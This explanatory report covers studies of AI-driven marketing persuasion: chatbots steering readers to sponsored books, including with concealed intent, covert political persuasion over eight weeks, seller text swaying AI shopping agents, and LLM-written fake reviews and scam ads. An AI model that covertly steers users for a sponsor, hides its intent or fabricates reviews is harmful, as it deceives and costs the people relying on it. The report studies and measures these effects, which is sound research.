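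Software marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. The search page showed ten results at a time, with the two sponsored books at the top. The chatbot found five books at a time and showed the sponsored one first. In one chat group, the chatbot described all the books neutrally, and in the other three, the researchers told it to steer people towards the sponsored ones.

After the task, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any promotion and, if so, of which books. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were actually sponsored, and participants who noticed no promotion scored zero. The table shows the average score for each group.

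| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with persuasion, told to conceal its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Salvi and his co-authors report that AI persuasion nearly tripled the rate at which people chose sponsored books, from 22.4% to 61.2%. That comparison combines two changes, replacing the search page with a chat and telling the model to persuade, but the other groups make it possible to separate them. Without any promotion, people would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time whatever their tastes, because the sponsored books were selected at random. Putting the sponsored book first in a neutral chat raised this by 6.8 points, and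 telling the model to persuade raised it by another 34.4. Replacing the search page with a neutral chat made a difference of only 4.4 points, which could easily be due to chance.

Persuasion therefore mattered far more than position or the chat format. But position may matter more in a real shop, where people in a hurry take the first acceptable result. These participants were in a paid study and had time to look around.

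The warning and labels lowered the choice of sponsored books by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1, so labels could still be moderately useful. The groups with labels and with concealed intent were in a second study, which began two weeks after the first ended, so comparing labelled with unlabelled persuasion assumes the two samples were alike. They probably were, since both came from the same panel and passed the same screening.

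Few people noticed the steering. Under open persuasion, 22.3% reported some kind of promotion. The detection score, which counts only those who could also name a sponsored book, was 17.9%. When the model concealed its intent, 14.6% reported promotion and the score was 9.5%. The published figures imply that around one person in ten reported promotion in the search and neutral chat groups, so concealed persuasion made people only slightly more suspicious than the order of the books did. However, concealment also reduced the rate at which people chose sponsored books by 20.5 percentage points.

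The researchers coded every book description in the persuasion chats to find out how the models persuaded people. Under open persuasion, descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer than those of other books and 65 percentage points more likely to refer to the reader's tastes. They were also 55 percentage points less likely to contain a caveat or warning. Clearly false praise was rare, but it was about 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books.

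The model's caveats about rival books were the best predictor of whether a reader chose a sponsored book. But only the model's instructions were randomly assigned, so the caveats may not have caused the choice. The model may add more of them when a reader already seems interested in the sponsored book. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning the model either to praise sponsored books or only to criticise the others.

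### A book or a dollar

Because choosing a free book is different from buying one, the researchers offered each participant $1 instead of the chosen book. The share who kept the book ranged from 30.3% to 38.7% across groups, and none of the differences between groups was statistically significant.

Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models genuinely convinced the people they steered, because those people kept their books about as often as everyone else. But most participants cared little about which book they got. In every group, more than 60% gave up their book for $1, and in a pilot nearly everyone took $2. People with such weak preferences are easy to steer, and a shopper about to spend $60 of her own money on a backpack may be harder to influence.

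If people kept sponsored books at the same rate as other books, about 35%, then roughly 21 in 100 people kept a sponsored book under open persuasion, compared with 8 in 100 after using the search page. The total number of books kept didn't clearly change, so under this assumption the sponsors' extra sales would have come mostly at the expense of other books. AI-made ads can similarly move buyers between two backpack companies.

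The researchers then told participants the purpose of the study, revealed which books had been sponsored and let them choose again between the book and the dollar. The share who kept the book fell by 1.2 percentage points in the search group (which could be chance), 3.2 in the neutral chat group and about 5 in each persuasion group. In the persuasion groups, about one in seven of those who had kept their book changed their minds.

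Some participants may have been annoyed at the experiment rather than disappointed in the book. The group with labels had known about the sponsorship all along, but its share also fell by 5.0 points. Participants also couldn't swap their book for another, so the second choice doesn't measure how many would have picked a different book if they had known about the steering. A test of harm would need to measure that.

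### Persuading people to donate

Larger experiments on AI persuasion have dealt with charity and politics. In one experiment from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 2,888 people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, some had a typed conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, others with one of 18 professional canvassers, and the rest had a typed conversation about an unrelated subject. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years.

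Compared with people who had talked about something else, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more, over three times the increase. When the researchers offered participants a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect.

The AI's advantage probably came from the amount it wrote. In related experiments on political opinions, its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. When the researchers restricted it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. These results fit the longer descriptions of sponsored books. They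 also suggest that a sales chatbot could persuade shoppers by giving many product details, some of them wrong, and that shoppers might not discover the errors until the product arrives.

Donations involve real money, as purchases do, but participants had only just been given the £1. No rival charity was competing for it, and donors got no product that might disappoint them. The canvassers also had to type, which may have made them less persuasive. The experiment shows that a conversation with an AI can change what people do with money, but not that an AI would have the same threefold advantage over shop assistants as it had over canvassers.

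### One conversation or eight weeks of hints

An AI assistant that someone uses every day has many chances to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether the effects accumulate. The researchers built a chatbot and randomly divided 3,160 registered voters who used it into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups also had a single conversation at the end in which an AI openly argued against their view.

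The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert arguments shifted answers by 1 percentage point, which is within the margin of error, and the open conversation shifted them by 21 points.

The covert arguments seldom reached anyone. After five weeks, only a third of the group had come across the subject. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, but 40% still never encountered it, and it came up in only about 3.4% of conversations. Being in the covert group raised the chance of hearing the intended side of the argument by 51 percentage points. If the arguments affected only those who heard them because of the experiment, the effect on these people was

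0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations,

which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

Part of the remaining gap probably comes from length and timing. Sentences that named the policy totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while the covert arguments might have been weeks old. The effect was larger, at 0.099, among people whose conversations offered an opening for a covert argument in the 24 hours before the survey, although these people may have differed from other users in other ways.

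More repetition didn't visibly increase the effect. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest openings, but their opinions moved no further. The covert group also found the chatbot slightly more biased and was less inclined to keep using it.

Shopping differs from this experiment in some ways that favour the seller. Someone who asks which backpack to buy has raised the subject herself, so the assistant doesn't need to wait for an opening. She may have no firm view on backpack brands, and the persuasion has to last only until she pays. But she can compare prices and read reviews, and she will learn to distrust the assistant if the bag is bad, which may not happen after a bad argument about economic policy.

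The measured effect also depends on who is included in the average. Suppose 2% of an assistant's users ask about backpacks during two months, and persuasion raises the share of them who choose the sponsored bag by 34 points, the same increase as in the book study. The sponsored bag then gains 34 buyers per 100 people shopping for a backpack, but only 0.7 per 100 users overall. The 1-point result from Velez and colleagues is an average over everyone in the covert group, while the book study included only people who were choosing a book.

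The book study lasted a single session, so it can't show whether steering becomes more or less effective with repetition. A shop could test this by randomly assigning each customer to an assistant with either neutral or persuasive instructions for six months. Tracking purchases, returns and how often customers came back to the assistant would show whether early gains lasted.

### Advertising in commercial chatbots

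OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by October over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were available in 89 countries. Advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Google, by contrast, said in January that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app (Fortune, 2026).

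OpenAI at first tested ads in ChatGPT only with adults on the free plan and the cheap Go plan. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads are labelled, appear separately from the answer and don't influence it. The company matches ads to the current conversation and, depending on a user's settings, to past chats. People who turn personalisation off still see ads based on the current chat, according to OpenAI's help pages.

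EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how OpenAI selects ads for ChatGPT. One system turns the conversation into search queries and lists of numbers that represent its content, and uses them to find possible ads. A language model also interprets the conversation and nominates candidates. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) adds that the model considers several turns of the conversation and that the ads compete in an auction.

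If this description is right, ChatGPT's ads resemble the neutral chat in the book study much more than the persuasive one, and the 61.2% figure is of little use for estimating their effect. An advertiser could check whether ChatGPT's answers are independent of the ads by switching its campaign on and off on random days and asking ChatGPT the same few hundred questions about backpacks each day. If its backpack appeared more often in the answers on campaign days, the ads would be influencing them. Velez and colleagues similarly argue that outside auditors can detect covert persuasion, because it has to appear in the chatbot's text.

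In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced tests of Sponsored Agents, a newer format that is closer to a salesperson. People can start a conversation with one after clicking on an ad. According to a Korean news report by 최 (2026), *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*, OpenAI marks these conversations as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier chat. The most comparable group in the book study is the one with labels, in which 55.5% chose a sponsored book. But those participants were talking to an adviser that recommended books from many publishers, whereas someone who clicks on a backpack company's ad presumably expects a sales pitch.

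Published results for ChatGPT's ads mostly count sales that followed an ad. OpenAI cites an online shop that earned three times its advertising costs over 28 days. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less per attributed customer than for search ads. Someone who asks ChatGPT to compare diet programmes may well be about to join one, so these figures could include many sales that would have happened anyway, as the figures for eBay's search ads did. OpenAI is also exploring experiments that compare geographic areas, which would be better evidence. One of its partners reports a statistically significant increase in sales for the wellness brand Dose.

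Comparing two ads in ChatGPT again raises the problem of divergent delivery. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay by the click or let the system optimise for results, and the system uses the conversation to choose the ad. An AI-written ad and a human-written one could therefore appear in quite different conversations.

### When an AI agent does the buying

Hannah could also have an AI agent choose and buy a good backpack for her. The agent works for her instead of the seller, but it has to read the seller's product pages. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sellers can influence such agents through the text on these pages.

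Researchers built a mock online shop that displayed eight real Amazon listings in two rows of four. Three models acted as buyers: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In each trial, a model received a picture of the page and had to choose a product that would suit a typical person. The researchers ran 200 trials for each of eight kinds of product, shuffling the listings' positions every time. They then picked one product at random from those that had sold, had another model rewrite its description to appeal to the buyer without inventing features, and repeated the 200 trials with the same shuffles.

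The new descriptions raised the product's share of purchases by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The rewrite made no statistically significant difference in three quarters of the 24 combinations of product and buyer, but it made a large difference in the rest, such as 21.8 points for a mousepad with GPT-4.1 and 23.6 for a phone cover with Gemini. Because the agent always bought exactly one of the eight products, any share one seller gained came from the others. If all eight sellers rewrote their descriptions, much of the advantage might disappear.

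A separate experiment randomly varied positions, prices, ratings and badges. The researchers summarised the results with a model in which each feature multiplies a product's weight in the agent's choice. If a product has a share *p* and a badge multiplies its weight by *m*, its new share is

*m* × *p* / (1 − *p* + *m* × *p*).

With Claude Sonnet 4, a "Sponsored" tag multiplied a product's weight by about 0.87, so a product with a 10% share would fall to 8.9%. An "Overall Pick" badge from the shop multiplied the weight by about 2.9, which would raise the same product to 24.3%. All three models favored products in the top row, but the most favored column varied by model. Telling the models to ignore position did little to reduce these effects.

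A researcher can restart an AI shopping agent and show it the same product page with a different description as if for the first time, which isn't possible with a human shopper. The agent's choices still vary somewhat from run to run, so Allouah and colleagues needed 200 trials, but that is far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of people an experiment on sales can require. Sellers can run such tests just as cheaply, and may tune their pages to whatever wording a popular agent favours.

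The exact numbers are out of date because much stronger models have replaced all three buyers. Newer models already made fewer mistakes when the researchers tested whether an agent would pick the one listing that cost less than otherwise identical ones. Preferences can also change abruptly between versions, so a description that makes one version more likely to choose a product may have no effect on the next. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring listings in the bottom row to favoring those in the top row.

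The agents also had no particular customer to satisfy. If Hannah asks for a bag that weighs less than 700 grams and fits under an airline seat, the agent can check those facts, and appealing prose should matter less. Telling the models to put price first did make them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" badge. A real shop could test how product descriptions affect actual orders by rewriting a random half of them and counting purchases by agents and people separately. It would also need to count returns, because Hannah may not see the bag properly until she opens the parcel.

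## Telling help from harm to the buyer

Suppose the backpack company tests two AI-written descriptions, one with the true claim that the bag fits under an airline seat and the other with the false claim that it is waterproof. Each leads to 50 extra sales. A holdout test would give both the same result, because it counts extra sales whatever their cause. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs a definition of harm and a way to measure it.

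### A definition and three cases

Marketing content harms a buyer if it leads her to a choice that she would not have made with accurate information. In money, the harm is what she would have gained from the informed choice minus what she gained from the one she made. Her gain from a choice is the product's actual value to her minus its price. The figures below are invented.

| What the company does | Hannah's informed choice | Her actual choice | Harm |
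|---|---|---|---|
| Its chatbot correctly answers a question about size | The $60 bag, worth $70 to her (gain $10) | The same bag (gain $10) | $0 |
| Its chatbot omits a cheaper equivalent | A $45 bag, worth $70 to her (gain $25) | The $60 bag, worth $70 to her (gain $10) | $15 |
| An AI image makes thin nylon look thick | No bag (gain $0) | The $60 bag, worth $55 to her (loss $5) | $5 |

The chatbot causes the sale by answering the question about size, since Hannah would have bought nothing without an answer. But she makes the same choice she would make with accurate information, so the sale does her no harm.

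The omission is harder to judge. Everything the chatbot writes is true, and Hannah gets a bag she likes, but she is $15 worse off than if it had mentioned last year's model, which costs $45 and differs only in colour. A rival across town might also sell an equivalent for $40, but advertisers don't normally list their rivals' prices, and if every omission counted as harm, nearly all advertising would be harmful. A reasonable limit is to count only the omission of facts that a buyer can expect from that source. A shop's chatbot that offers to find the best bag in its range should mention last year's model, while an AI agent that shops on Hannah's behalf should also check the rival.

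The flattering image harms some buyers and not others. Ted wants a bag for his laptop and doesn't care about the nylon, so he would also have bought it after seeing an accurate picture. A researcher therefore has to estimate how many buyers are like Hannah. This requires comparing the AI image with an accurate picture rather than a professional photograph, because photographers flatter products too.

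The definition also covers purchases that never happen, as when a fake one-star review puts Hannah off a bag she would have liked. It excludes lies that change nobody's choice, though a regulator may still punish them.

### What each measure detects

| Measure | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Returns | Faults that buyers notice and think worth the trouble of a return | Deceptions that nobody discovers, and cheap goods that people throw away |
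| Ratings | Disappointment among buyers who post ratings | Buyers who stay silent; fake reviews can also distort the average |
| Complaints to authorities | Losses that victims recognise and report | Small losses, and victims who are too embarrassed to complain |
| Money lost | The scale of the damage | What the buyer got for her money, and what she would have lost anyway |
| Choosing again after full disclosure | Harm that buyers would never have discovered | Harm outside experiments; annoyance can also look like regret |

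Suppose a false description leads 100 people to buy the bag, 50 of them notice the fault, and 20 of those return it. The return rate then counts only a fifth of the misled buyers. In the case of the omitted $45 bag it counts none, because Hannah's bag is fine and she never hears of the cheaper one. The online retailer found no clear rise in returns or fall in ratings with AI content, which is some evidence against harm that buyers noticed but hardly any against harm they didn't notice.

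Asking people to choose again avoids this problem, but annoyance may affect their answers, as it may have in the book study. Giving a random group the accurate information before they choose would be a cleaner test. If 12% of shoppers buy the bag after seeing the flattering picture and 9% buy it after seeing an accurate one, the flattering picture led at least 3 in 100 shoppers to buy a bag they would not have bought after seeing the accurate one. The true number could be higher, because the flattering picture may also have put off some shoppers who would have bought the bag after seeing the accurate one.

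### Reviews by customers who don't exist

Fake reviews can mislead shoppers, and they make ratings less useful as a measure of harm. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can recognise fake reviews. They took 25 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and had ChatGPT o1 write 25 fake ones. To make the fakes convincing, they analysed thousands of real reviews, then told the model to vary the length, use some slang and make about five mistakes in every ten reviews. A group of 288 British adults judged all 50.

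Participants distinguished real reviews from fakes correctly 50.8% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing. They judged 65.8% of the real reviews to be real, but also 64.2% of the fakes. Confident participants did no better than hesitant ones. All of them knew they were looking for fakes, so ordinary shoppers probably catch even fewer. Participants were also more suspicious of praise than of criticism, which suggests that fake negative reviews of a rival's product are especially hard to spot.

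Seven language models from early 2025 did no better, scoring between 36% and 50%. Grok-3 labelled every review as real. Purpose-built detectors have since become very accurate on longer texts, but the real reviews averaged only 36 words, which gives any detector little text to analyse. Meng and colleagues conclude that review sites can prevent automated fraud only by verifying purchases.

The study shows that AI-written reviews fool people, but not that they change what people buy. A fake review does the buyer no harm if it describes the product accurately, or if the buyer would have chosen the product anyway. To measure harm, researchers could give people real money to spend in a mock shop with five backpacks. They would add AI-written praise to the worst backpack for a random half of the shoppers, then count how many more people in that half chose it than in the other.

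### Pictures of products

There is much less evidence on deceptive product pictures. Sostav.ru's *43% американцев столкнулись с вводящей в заблуждение рекламой с ИИ* (2026), an article on a Russian advertising news site, describes a survey by the company Auros that tested whether Americans could recognise AI-generated products. On average, participants correctly recognised real products 52% of the time and wholly generated ones 42% of the time. When the product was real but AI had altered the picture, only 20% identified it correctly, while 60% thought AI had generated the whole picture and 21% took it for an ordinary photograph. The article gives no sample size, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

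Buyers can be hurt by misjudging whether a product is real. They may pay for an invented backpack that nobody can deliver. They may also pass up a real backpack they would have liked because it is shown on a generated mountain path and they assume the bag is invented too, in which case an honest seller also loses a sale.

In the same survey, 43% of people said that AI ads had misled them. This is a poor measure of harm, because people can't report deceptions they never discovered, and they may count ads that fooled them for a moment but did them no harm.

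People who recognise a generated picture still may not know what will arrive, since the picture can be accurate and even a genuine photograph can make the bag look better than it is. A more direct test of whether the picture misleads buyers would show people either the generated picture or a plain photograph, ask how much they would pay, then hand them the bag and ask again. If offers fell by $10 among people who had seen the generated picture and by $2 among those who had seen the photograph, the generated picture would have inflated expectations by about $8 more than the photograph did.

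### Scam ads with invented experts

A scam usually leaves the victim with nothing for her money, so it almost certainly harms her. An experiment in *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024), a report by the Ontario Securities Commission, the province's investment regulator, tested whether AI makes scam ads more persuasive. The Commission gave each of 2,010 Canadians an imaginary $10,000 to divide among six offers in a mock social-media feed. Part of the participants' pay depended on how well their investments did.

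Three of the offers imitated legitimate investments, and three were scams. One group saw conventional scams with clumsy grammar and formatting. The other groups saw AI-enhanced versions, including a generated video in which an invented expert recommended a cryptocurrency.

Participants put 22% more money, or 9 percentage points, into the AI-enhanced scams than into the conventional ones. This implies that they put about 50% of their money into the AI-enhanced scams, compared with 41% for the conventional ones. Since half of the offers were scams, someone who invested at random would also have put 50% into them. Participants therefore did somewhat better than chance at avoiding the conventional scams, but no better than chance at avoiding the AI-enhanced ones.

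One of the AI versions also promised profits from an AI trading algorithm, so part of the increase may have come from a more attractive offer rather than more polish. The published result combines all three scams, so we can't tell how much the invented expert contributed. The researchers considered it inappropriate to test deepfakes of real people, which might work even better. Participants had to invest the whole $10,000, whereas real investors can keep their money, so the experiment doesn't show how often people fall for such ads.

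In one group that saw the AI-enhanced scams, a post that listed the warning signs beforehand reduced the money invested in the scams by 10%. In another, a simulated browser plug-in that flagged suspicious offers reduced it by 31%. The plug-in also gave one legitimate offer a yellow, medium-risk warning. People seemed to react to yellow warnings about as strongly as to red ones, so a tool with many false alarms could steer them away from sound investments.

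### Why complaints don't show how much of the loss AI caused

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists $20.9 billion in losses reported to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025. The 22,364 complaints that the FBI classes as AI-related accounted for $893 million of that total.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
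| Investment scams | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Romance and other confidence scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Non-payment or non-delivery | $503 million | $3.7 million | 0.7% |
| All types | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

Non-delivery is the category closest to ordinary shopping. It includes buyers who receive nothing or inferior goods, but the FBI counts them together with sellers who never get paid.

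A complaint counts as AI-related if it contains a reference to AI. That would include a man who lost his savings to a fake "AI trading bot" run entirely by people, but not a woman who never realised that the friendly adviser messaging her was a program. The FBI argues that the gap between the $632 million and the total for investment scams shows that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may be true, but the gap would be the same if most of the scammers hadn't used AI.

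The FBI also didn't record references to AI in its figures for older victims in 2023 and 2024, so those figures can't show a trend. A rise next year could mean only that more victims mention AI.

Even a perfect record of which scams used AI wouldn't show how much of the loss AI caused, because many victims would have lost money to a human-written version. If AI increased a scam's takings by 22%, as in the Ontario experiment, it would account for 0.22 ÷ 1.22, or 18%, of the money lost, which is about $114 million of the $632 million. This figure is only illustrative, because the Ontario participants risked imaginary money, and scammers also use AI to hold thousands of conversations at once, which can increase the number of victims as well as the amount each one loses.

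### What regulators have to prove

Regulators usually don't have to show that a particular buyer suffered harm. The *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took effect on 21 October 2024. It prohibits businesses from writing, creating or selling a review that materially misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether she used the product, or what her experience was. Under the FTC's usual standard, a misrepresentation is material if it is likely to affect people's choices. The ban applies whether a person or a model wrote the review.

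How much the FTC must prove about a company's knowledge depends on what the company did. If the backpack company has a model write 50 reviews by invented hikers, the FTC does not have to show that the company knew they were false. If the company buys the reviews from an agency, the FTC must show that the company knew or should have known they were false. The same test applies to a company that spreads false testimonials about its products. The provision on buying reviews does not apply to a website that only hosts them.

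Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). To collect them, the FTC must also show, under the FTC Act, that the company knew its conduct was deceptive and prohibited by the rule, or that the circumstances imply it knew.

Deceptive product pictures and scam ads fall under the FTC Act's general ban on deceptive practices. The FTC has to show that an ad is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice, but doesn't have to prove that the advertiser intended to deceive.

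The EU's counterpart is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which member states enforce through their own laws. Since May 2022, its blacklist has banned traders from submitting or commissioning false consumer reviews. It also bans them from claiming that reviews come from real buyers unless they have taken reasonable steps to check. Authorities don't have to prove that a blacklisted practice affected anyone's choice.

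For other misleading ads, EU authorities must show that the ad is likely to deceive the average consumer and lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made. This test is close to the definition of harm used here, but it requires only a likely effect. The directive applies a similar test to ads that leave out important facts, so the $45 bag could matter legally too. Labelling an ad as AI-generated doesn't make a false claim in it lawful.

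The FTC took its first public enforcement step under the reviews rule on 22 December 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. The letters are not findings that the companies broke the rule. Inside Privacy's *Consumer Reviews Rule* reports that the US Justice Department and the Attorney General of Illinois sued Premium Home Service and its owner on 11 May 2026 under the rule and other laws. The complaint seeks civil penalties and, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*, partly concerns whether the company's reviews were truthful. Minnesota filed a similar lawsuit at the same time.

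The FTC based its warning letters on consumer complaints and information from the companies, as Arnold & Porter note. Enforcement that starts from complaints is likely to miss reviews that nobody recognises as fake.
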